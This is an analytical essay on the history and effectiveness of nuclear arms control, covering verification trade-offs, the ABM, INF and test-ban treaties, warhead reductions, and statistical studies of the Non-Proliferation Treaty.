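Optimists have to grant Hedley Bull's point that the accords of the 1960s and 1970s lowered the risk of nuclear war but also served the superpowers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". Bull, whom Cameron quotes, wrote one of the founding books on arms control. A country with a bomb is harder to coerce. China tested one in 1964 even though the CIA thought the country was "near the margin of bare subsistence", which suggested that many other poor countries could do the same. The Gilpatric committee warned Johnson that if they did, American influence would shrink in Asia and the Middle East, and eventually in Europe. Soviet leaders worried about their own influence too, and many governments in both halves of Europe came to suspect that the superpowers were arranging to run the world together.

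The treaties could have succeeded even if Bull is right, because an arrangement that favours the strong can also make the weak safer. His point may even explain part of their success, since the superpowers found it easiest to cooperate when other countries had to give up the most. But it affects how much credit the superpowers deserve, because part of the "worse outcome" they prevented was a loss of their own power. A country such as India could reasonably object to making sacrifices to protect that power.

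### Deterrence and the long peace

Miller agrees that deterrence was enough to prevent nuclear use before 1970, when it was unregulated. But it came with an enormous arms race and with confrontations over Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Berlin and Cuba, any of which might have escalated. This is his reply to sceptics who might say that the agreements were unnecessary because neither superpower would have attacked a country that could destroy it in return.

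Deterrence also needed help to remain stable, because new technology kept making one side's weapons look vulnerable. Soviet aircraft threatened American bombers based near the Soviet Union, missiles threatened long-range bombers, and more accurate missiles later threatened silos. Schelling warned that in a crisis, one side might strike only because it thought the other was about to, and the other might be about to for the same reason. Optimists therefore see arms control as a way to make deterrence safer, and think it makes little sense to ask which of the two kept the peace.

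This argument is stronger than Miller's comparison between the periods before and after 1970. His unregulated period includes the hotline and the test ban, and its worst crisis, over Cuba, came in 1962, seven years before the SALT talks began. The combined stockpile peaked at over 70,000 weapons in 1986, well into the period he calls managed. Fear after the Cuban crisis, better satellites and missile submarines could explain much of the calm that followed. Cameron gives optimists better evidence by linking the end of the Berlin crises to the understanding over Germany that came with the test ban.

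Some historians and political scientists doubt that the superpowers ever fully accepted their vulnerability to each other. Miller cites recent books by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which emphasise how persistently governments competed for an advantage. If they are right, the ideas that Adler traces influenced policy less than the ABM Treaty suggests. But deterrence would also have been less secure, which weakens the claim that it could have kept the peace on its own.

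## Why restraint stopped where it did: inspection, military advantage and domestic politics

In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences and launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In 1987 the Soviet Union admitted inspectors after refusing them for decades. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. There are three main explanations for why restraint stopped where it did. Governments may have been unable to check a wider agreement without giving away military secrets. They may have protected the weapons in which they led because they wanted an advantage. Or domestic politics may have determined what they could offer and whether they thought a rival worth bargaining with.

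### Why a government might refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive even for the side that wins. If two rivals can foresee where a race will leave them, they could agree to that outcome at the start and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why governments seldom do this, is incomplete, because a government that means to comply could prove it by letting its rival inspect.

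They argue that governments face a transparency-security trade-off, because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that would help a rival in a war or an arms race, such as where forces are and how well they work. Soviet leaders had this problem with the Baruch Plan's survey of mines, and Americans worried about their own secrets too. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

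Coe and Vaynman turn the idea into a bargaining model. State B might arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period they divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in total. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives it a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both do what they would have done without one, which may mean an arms race or a war. With no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

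δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the present value of a benefit worth 1 next period.
- λ is the probability that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the probability that A detects a period of secret arming with its own spies and satellites.
- k is what one period of arming costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
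- V is what B would get if A caught it and the deal collapsed.
- S is the surplus, meaning the value of everything in dispute over all future periods, 1/(1−δ), minus what A and B would get between them if the deal collapsed. A cannot offer B a bigger reward than this without making itself worse off than it would be with no deal.

The left side of the inequality is B's expected loss from cheating for one period. B loses its reward if it succeeds in arming, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain, which is the chance of a stronger position minus the cost of trying to arm.

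Suppose δ is 0.9, so that everything in dispute is worth 10 over time. B has a 10 percent chance of arming in each period (λ = 0.1), each attempt costs 0.05, and success would be worth 5 more to B than getting caught. The right side is then 0.40. If a deal would save the two states a combined 2, A must detect cheating about 14 percent of the time. If it would save only 0.5, A must detect it about 88 percent of the time. The table also shows what happens if B can arm twice as fast or has half as much to gain.

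| Surplus from the deal (S) | Chance of arming per period (λ) | Gain from cheating (W−V) | Detection needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 32% |

The 14 percent figure is lower than one might expect. If B kept cheating until it either succeeded or got caught, it would have a 45 percent chance of succeeding. The deal can still hold because B would be risking a large reward. The last row helps explain why a cap on weapons is easier to monitor than a ban, because a few hidden bombs would matter much less if each side already had a hundred than if each had promised to have none.

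These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the surplus from ending a real arms race. But they show why asking whether a treaty is "verifiable" makes little sense without also asking how much a cheater could gain and how much it would lose.

### What changes when inspectors arrive

Inspectors raise the chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible. This result depends on their assumption that B cannot make much progress toward getting its weapons in a single period. In the example above, a deal that saved less than about 0.44 would fail even if A were certain to detect cheating, because B would still have one chance in ten of getting its weapons before A could react.

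In practice, inspectors see more than they came to check. If A's inspectors learn enough, A may do better by attacking, or by building weapons aimed at B's weak points, than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and refuse to let them in. The information also reduces the surplus, because it gives A a better alternative to the deal. Suppose inspections make a conflict worth 1 more to A and no less to B. The surplus in the first row of the table falls from 2 to 1, and the detection rate needed rises from 14 to 38 percent. Inspections therefore help only if they raise the detection rate by more than they raise the rate needed. No deal is possible if the least openness that will reassure A is more than the most that is safe for B.

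How much inspectors must see depends on what an agreement bans. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are large and few, and many are civilian. Turning that material into a weapon takes so little space that a country could hide the work on any of its military bases, so a ban on it would require inspectors to see far more. Inspections are also less risky for a country with a free press and privately owned factories, because its rivals already know much of what inspectors would find.

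Iraq in the 1990s faced about the worst version of this problem. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had, and the United States went to war over those supposed weapons in 2003.

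### Battleships but not aircraft

The great powers signed naval treaties at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 that limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. The treaties did not provide for inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but thought that a "large excess would be readily detected". It was too confident about tonnage, since Germany later hid a large excess in the *Bismarck*, but nobody could hide a whole battleship.

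Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because much of what they needed also had civilian uses. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription had trained soldiers in ordinary jobs. France would not accept limits on either without inspections. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and the British and the French thought this had worked.

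Britain nevertheless refused to admit inspectors, because they would have discovered how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help France against a German attack, and the French might have stopped relying on that promise if they had seen British stocks. American officials similarly feared that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

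Although the trade-off explains well why governments could limit ships and not aircraft, it does not explain the numbers they chose. The United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of battleships for every ten of their own. In return, as Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan the advantage close to home, so each side was stronger where it most wanted to be.

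### The Pentagon's search for an edge

Maurer finds the same motive behind the ABM Treaty. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce much better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with twelve sites across the country. That August the vice president had to break a Senate tie over money for the first phase, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for all twelve. They began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised.

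In April 1970 the United States proposed a limit of one or two missile-defense sites on each side, and the Soviets accepted it in principle. After the Senate debate that summer, it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile silos, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and the delegations spent most of a year arguing about it. The Pentagon next wanted to put short-range interceptors beside every American silo, which would have required thousands of interceptors, while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers, and dropped the idea.

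Laird and Packard did get their way on testing. They preferred a treaty that let the United States keep testing missile defences, even though it gave the Soviets more room to cheat. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. They also got a clause that allowed either country to withdraw, which the United States used thirty years later. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the result as a bargain between people with different time horizons. Officials who thought missile defences dangerous got strict limits at once, and those who wanted an American lead got time to develop one.

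Against this kind of argument, Coe and Vaynman say that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, so the desire for an edge cannot by itself prevent a deal. In their model, the stronger side gets better terms. But the model assumes that both sides know how much the new weapons would achieve. Laird and Packard expected the United States to win a race in missile defence, and Soviet leaders were not going to accept a quarter as many sites as the Americans because of that forecast. When rivals disagree about who would win a race, there may be no terms that both prefer to racing.

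### Congress, new leaders and unrest

Some earlier scholars thought that domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so suspicious senators could insist on more verification than the Soviet Union would accept. Coe and Vaynman answer that the senators were an obstacle only because inspections were dangerous. If inspections had been harmless, both governments could have accepted as many as the most suspicious senator wanted. This argument explains disputes over verification well, but it does not cover the ABM Treaty, where senators changed the American position by nearly refusing to pay for anti-ballistic missiles.

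In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) finds that agreements become more likely when a change of leader or public unrest in a rival country makes that country harder to predict. The finding is surprising because political scientists usually associate uncertainty with war. Her count of about 225 agreements since 1713 includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as bargains between equals.

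To illustrate Vaynman's reasoning, suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat on any deal. It will not bother to negotiate. Then the rival gets a new leader, and the government's estimate falls to 60 percent. It still expects cheating, but the chance that the rival would comply has risen from 10 percent to 40. A deal may now be worth trying, provided that inspectors would catch any cheating early. Vaynman calls this "risking". She uses "hedging" for what friendlier governments do when they become less sure of each other, which is to write down restraints they had left informal and add some light monitoring.

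The book grew out of a 2014 thesis in which Vaynman tested the idea on agreements between 1816 and 2007. Both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, even after she controlled for other causes. Her case studies in the book include the INF Treaty, the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But a new leader may want different things as well as being harder to predict, and it is hard to separate these two effects using a statistical link between upheaval and agreements.

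### The freeze that failed in 1964

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The Soviet Union refused the extensive inspections that the United States wanted. Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American officials were uneasy about the inspections too. They feared that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would reveal how American warheads worked and how they got past defences. The officials decided that admitting inspectors to the plants that made these vehicles was not in the American interest, but that they could not check Soviet compliance without such inspections.

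According to the State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting that year, senior officials had still not agreed on basic terms: how to control launchers, whether to limit research and prototype tests, which missile defences to include, or whether spot inspections would need aerial support.

Eight years later the superpowers froze the number of their launchers in SALT I without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let the United States count launchers well enough to stop asking for inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a similar arrangement for today, when Russia opposes intrusive inspections.

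Satellites are probably only part of the explanation, because American satellites had already disproved the missile gap in 1961, three years before the freeze proposal. Their coverage improved later, but officials also had to become willing to rely on remote sensors. In December 1964, during a debate about a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed replacing inspections with better detection methods "until these developments are in being and proven", according to ACDA (2025), an official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

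The military balance had changed as well. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union objected for this reason too. By 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. We would therefore expect a deal to fail in 1964 and succeed in 1972 whether the obstacle was inspection or military advantage, so comparing the two years cannot show which it was.

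The freeze fits Vaynman's argument less well. Johnson became president in November 1963, after Kennedy's assassination, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. By her argument, two new leaders in less than a year should have improved the chances of an agreement. Her claim is about averages, so one failure does not refute it, but the failure suggests that uncertainty about a rival does little to bring about an agreement when neither side can tolerate the inspections that would make the risk acceptable.

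### Why there was no ban on MIRVs

MIRVs are a better test of whether inspection was the only obstacle. The two governments discussed MIRVs and missile defences in the same talks, and had the same satellites to check on each other, but limited only the defences. Kieninger showed that an early ban on MIRV flight tests would not have needed inspectors, so if inspection had been the only obstacle, such a ban should have been about as feasible as the ABM Treaty.

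In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but insisted on on-site inspection. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still have allowed tests. Neither offer would have required the side making it to give up much. The Americans had been testing since 1968 and could expect the Soviets to refuse inspectors. The Soviets had not yet tested a MIRV, and a ban on tests would have made it very hard for them to catch up.

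The American demand for inspectors may not be evidence for the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted on its own territory, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. It is hard to be sure that this was such a case, but Nixon had already rejected a test moratorium that would have needed no inspectors.

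The main difference between missile defences and MIRVs was their political standing in Washington. The Senate had come within a vote of refusing money for missile defences, so a treaty limiting them took away little that the Pentagon could count on getting. MIRVs were already in testing, and Nixon could keep the American lead by continuing the programme, without depending on another close vote. Military advantage and domestic politics together explain why missile defences were limited and MIRVs were not. The trade-off does not explain it, because it became important only later, once the missiles had passed their tests and counting their warheads required inspectors.

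### From "anytime, anywhere" to one factory gate

INF missiles were small and travelled on vehicles that could move at night, so satellites could not count them the way they counted silos. In the first round of talks in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", at almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused. When a treaty began to look likely a few years later, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see of stealth technology and radar in American factories. They started to call the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have entitled the Soviets to inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA wanted to give up on-site inspections altogether.

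The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would not. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. Inspectors who opened every container would have learned far more about the SS-25 than the Soviets were willing to show. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed container, which was enough to tell the missiles apart and revealed little else. The final treaty put monitors at the gate of one factory in each country and added short-notice inspections at other sites. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but accepted this because stricter inspections would have exposed American secrets as well. The Soviets remained wary, and later complained that the scanner's images were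 several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

The trade-off explains this design very well but explains the timing less convincingly. Soviet factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but different people were deciding how closely to guard them. In August 1986 Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The politicians outvoted him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

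Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that Soviet leaders had reassessed the risk and found it small. It is also evidence that domestic politics mattered, since inspections threatened the generals' reputation more than the country's safety and could give Gorbachev more control over the military. By 1987 his negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside the factories, when the Americans were asking only for inspections at the gates. Some of these offers may have been bluffs. Military advantage has less to do with the inspections, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* mentions the view that Gorbachev conceded so much because he was politically weak and needed an agreement.

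On 10 September 1987 Reagan's advisers met to settle how much verification to demand from the Soviet Union. According to Vaynman, they argued over whether Gorbachev and the other new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had meanwhile been studying Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the 1986 elections and the scandal over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran. As Vaynman's account of risking would predict, the two governments signed the INF Treaty that December with their doubts unresolved and accepted more intrusive inspections than ever before.

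But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982, to Yuri Andropov, and in 1984, to Konstantin Chernenko. The Americans had reason to be uncertain about both men, and neither change produced a treaty. Gorbachev's actual aims therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as American uncertainty about them.

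## Whether the treaties changed what states did

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent. Most of the fall happened in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate for the Federation of American Scientists. Recent arms control agreements therefore cannot be the main cause, though officials often credit them. Older agreements could be, but START I dates from 1991, as do the collapse of the Soviet Union and large cuts that the American and Soviet governments made without a treaty, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

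### Where the warheads went

No treaty required the superpowers to dismantle warheads, so the treaties could reduce the total number of warheads only indirectly, by leaving warheads with nothing to carry them.

Warhead counts put a rough upper limit on this effect. By Gottemoeller's figures, each side had about 12,000 long-range warheads deployed before START I. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in 2026 the United States had 1,670 and Russia 1,796, so about 20,500 had left deployment. Even if the treaties caused all of these withdrawals and both governments then dismantled every withdrawn warhead, that would explain only 35 percent of the worldwide fall in warheads since 1986. Adding the few thousand warheads from missiles that the INF Treaty abolished would still leave more than half of the fall unexplained.

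Much of the rest was short-range weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, which no treaty limited. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its own and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later. Bush announced further steps in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, replied the next day. These exchanges took about four months, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate.

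These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The United States destroyed about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and its total stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) attributes most of that drop to the initiatives rather than to START I. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) notes that the American stockpile never fell so far so quickly before or since.

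Soviet leaders had a pressing reason to agree. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, they were especially worried about losing control of the short-range weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. They would probably have wanted to withdraw those weapons whatever the Americans did. This fits Gray's argument that governments can cut weapons without a treaty once their quarrel is over.

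The initiatives Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 do not fit the claim that arms control is unimportant. Schelling had proposed this kind of reciprocal restraint in 1960, and the initiatives were arms control by his definition. They also came two months after START I was signed, between governments that had been admitting each other's inspectors for three years. Nobody can say whether Bush and Gorbachev would have moved so fast without that experience.

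A serious weakness of the initiatives was that neither government had a legal duty to keep its promises or a right to check whether the other had kept its own. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia still has nearly 1,800 short-range warheads, all apparently in storage. Without inspections, it is hard to tell how fully Moscow kept its promises.

Governments also retired weapons for reasons of their own. The American stockpile had already fallen by about a third between its peak of some 31,000 in the 1960s and 1990, even though the number of long-range weapons rose for much of that time. Britain, which has never accepted a treaty limit on its arsenal, cut the warheads on each of its missile submarines from 48 to 40. In 2021 it raised its self-imposed ceiling on its stockpile to 260. Cost must have mattered too, above all in Moscow, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the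 end of the Cold War, because a government that no longer expects an attack is also less willing to pay for weapons.

### Why a good record of compliance proves little

Optimists can point out that the superpowers mostly kept their agreements, despite exceptions such as the Krasnoyarsk radar. By the early 1990s, some scholars had concluded from similar records in other fields that states generally comply with treaties without much threat of punishment. They thought most breaches came from vague wording or a lack of means to comply, so it was better to help violators than to punish them.

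Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply that this conclusion ignores how states choose their treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise comply with their treaties easily by signing only those that require what they already intend to do.

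The treaties we can observe are not a fair sample of those that states might have signed, which creates a selection problem. Downs and colleagues therefore consider a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A state that keeps a shallow treaty has given up little, so its compliance is almost no evidence of whether it would keep a demanding one.

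A model of trade shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent, and either can punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to hold a cut of 5 percent. The largest cut that any threat can hold is about 37 percent, and that requires the threat of ending the agreement for good. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to missiles whenever each side would like the other to disarm while it keeps its own.

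By this standard SALT I was shallow, since it froze launchers roughly where they stood. SALT II was not much deeper. It would have required some cuts in launchers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that total weapons could have grown by 50 to 70 percent, counting the cruise missiles the treaty permitted on bombers. Both governments could comply and still do nearly everything they had planned.

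The Washington naval treaty was the most ambitious of the arms treaties discussed, and it also had the most trouble with compliance. It limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. This is what we would expect if demanding treaties are harder to keep, though one treaty is not enough to establish a rule.

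The INF Treaty and START I are difficult for this argument, because both were deep and both countries largely carried them out without any formal system of punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but doubt that these two were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system that built the weapons was disappearing. They write that nobody would measure the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

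The warning that a treaty may only require what a state would have done anyway is fair for START I, which the Soviet Union signed in its last months. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev signed four years before the collapse, when the Soviet armed forces still had uses for the missiles. A treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise do, can also change over time. The ABM Treaty constrained the Pentagon little in 1972, when Congress would barely fund missile defences. By 2002 American officials wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea, and they withdrew because the treaty prevented this.

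### Counting the tests before and after 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a good small case to study because outsiders can count nuclear explosions better than warheads and because two nuclear powers refused to sign. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. "Signatories" means the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

| | Through 1963 | From 1964 |
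|---|---|---|
| Signatories, in the atmosphere | 455 | 0 |
| Signatories, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| All other countries | 9 | 257 |
| World total | 600 | 1,456 |

Taken alone, the first row makes the treaty look like a complete success, and the last might make it look like a failure. Countries carried out about 32 tests a year through 1963 and about 49 a year from then until the last American test in 1992.

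This comparison depends heavily on the starting year. The early years lower the first average, since the United States had few bombs to test in the 1940s and the Soviet Union had none until 1949. From 1958 to 1962 the world averaged 74 tests a year, with 178 in 1962 alone, so testing slowed after the treaty compared with that period. That period also includes the moratorium. The three powers carried out no tests in 1959 and 1960, but they had rushed through 116 just before and during the start of the pause, and they caught up after it ended. The moratorium probably changed the dates of many tests without preventing them.

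The treaty may not have caused the zero in the first row. The signatories might have moved their tests underground anyway, because the public was alarmed about fallout and the United States had already learned to test there. The best available comparison is with France and China, which did not sign. Together they exploded 73 devices in the atmosphere, at least 64 of them after the treaty, since China first tested in October 1964 and France had made only nine tests of any kind by the end of 1963.

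France and China are imperfect comparisons for the superpowers, because both were still developing their first weapons and had less experience of testing underground. Both also eventually stopped atmospheric tests, France after 1974 and China after 1980, which suggests that public and diplomatic pressure could work on countries outside the treaty. Still, the treaty seems very likely to have ended the superpowers' atmospheric testing earlier and more completely than pressure alone would have. The Soviet Union had gone straight back to atmospheric testing after the previous pause, which had no signed agreement.

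### Kennedy's fifteen or twenty, and today's nine

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them.

| Country | First test | Warheads, start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
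| Soviet Union/Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 |

The gap between the fifteen or twenty nuclear states Kennedy warned of and the actual nine does not by itself show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, though the treaty is often credited with it. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger, and he was describing what might happen "unless we are successful". Such forecasts also tended to start from what countries could build, and many that could build a bomb did not want one. In 1975 Wohlstetter and his colleagues, whose report Miller and Arbatov cite, expected some forty countries to have the technical means by 1985. If they were roughly right, most of the countries that could have built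 a bomb chose not to, for whatever reason.

The record of the treaty's members does not by itself show that the treaty restrained them, because the selection problem applies here too. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew. But suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and all of them join, while the other 20 stay outside and half of those start weapons programmes. No member would then have a programme and 50 percent of non-members would, even though the treaty had not changed any country's decision.

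The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they collected, six had found less proliferation among members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant link. Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated from its circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched observations of members with very similar observations of non-members. If two countries seem equally likely to have joined and only one did, a difference in their later behaviour is better evidence that membership mattered.

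In the matched sample, countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

Matching can account only for what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't, so two countries that match on the measured traits may have had different intentions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, and reports that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. It also suggests that statistics may never settle the question, because no country joined at random. There are few cases of proliferation to study, and historians still disagree about when some programmes began and ended.

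The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives more of the credit to American pressure. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against countries seeking the bomb believable. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these sanctions worked mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons programme. They look like a failure because they have seldom stopped a programme that was already under way. A leader whose country depended on American trade or protection could foresee losing it and decide against a bomb. Only isolated governments, which had little to lose from sanctions, went ahead.

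Miller therefore thinks selection gives sanctions a poor record that makes them look weaker than they are, whereas Downs and colleagues think it gives treaties a good record that exaggerates their power.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Nicholas Miller finds that American threats could halt even an existing weapons programme like Taiwan's if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His evidence includes statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their security. The timing of new programmes also supports his argument. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile of his research, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. If the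 Non-Proliferation Treaty had been enough, the decline should have come sooner after it took effect in 1970. Taiwan ratified the treaty that year and still worked toward a bomb.

The timing does not rule out an effect from the treaty, however, because many important countries joined only in the mid-1970s or later. Some of them joined under pressure. Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, to keep China guessing about Japanese intentions. After India's nuclear test in 1974 he reversed that advice, and the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that stayed outside. American pressure may therefore explain part of the difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found between members and non-members. But the pressure worked partly through the treaty, which gave Washington a specific commitment to demand and provided for inspectors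 who could report whether a country had complied.

### A verdict on numbers, types, tests and spread

The treaties had the least effect on the number of weapons. Warheads multiplied under the SALT ceilings. START I required deep cuts in deployed forces, but both governments wanted them by then, so it probably did more to lock in the cuts than to cause them. The larger fall in total warheads came more from the end of the Cold War and the withdrawals of 1991 than from the treaties.

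The fall in warhead numbers has almost ended. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. The world total is still shrinking only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Britain are all thought to be adding to their stockpiles, and none of them has negotiated a limit on its arsenal. The United States and Russia also have several times as many warheads as any other country and less reason to want more, so treaties may not explain the difference.

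Bans on particular types of weapon had a clearer effect. The INF Treaty made both superpowers destroy modern missiles that they had only recently deployed, and neither had shown much sign of giving them up on its own. Later events support this. Perkovich notes that Russia eventually cheated by deploying a forbidden missile, which it would have had no need to do unless the ban was keeping it from a weapon it wanted. Since the treaty ended in 2019, Russia has fielded the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry several warheads, and has fired a conventional version at Ukraine. States could also remove a type of weapon without a treaty. The United States gave up its nuclear artillery under the 1991 initiatives and has not brought it back.

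The 1963 treaty changed where the superpowers tested but did not clearly change how much. The end of underground testing at first owed little to a treaty. Moscow stopped in 1991 and Washington in 1992, before governments negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. France and China kept testing during the talks and finished a few months before they signed in 1996, much as Downs and colleagues would predict. The treaty is still not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so. Yet the only countries known to have tested since 1996 are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which signed it. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials allege China, which did sign, carried out a secret test in 2020.

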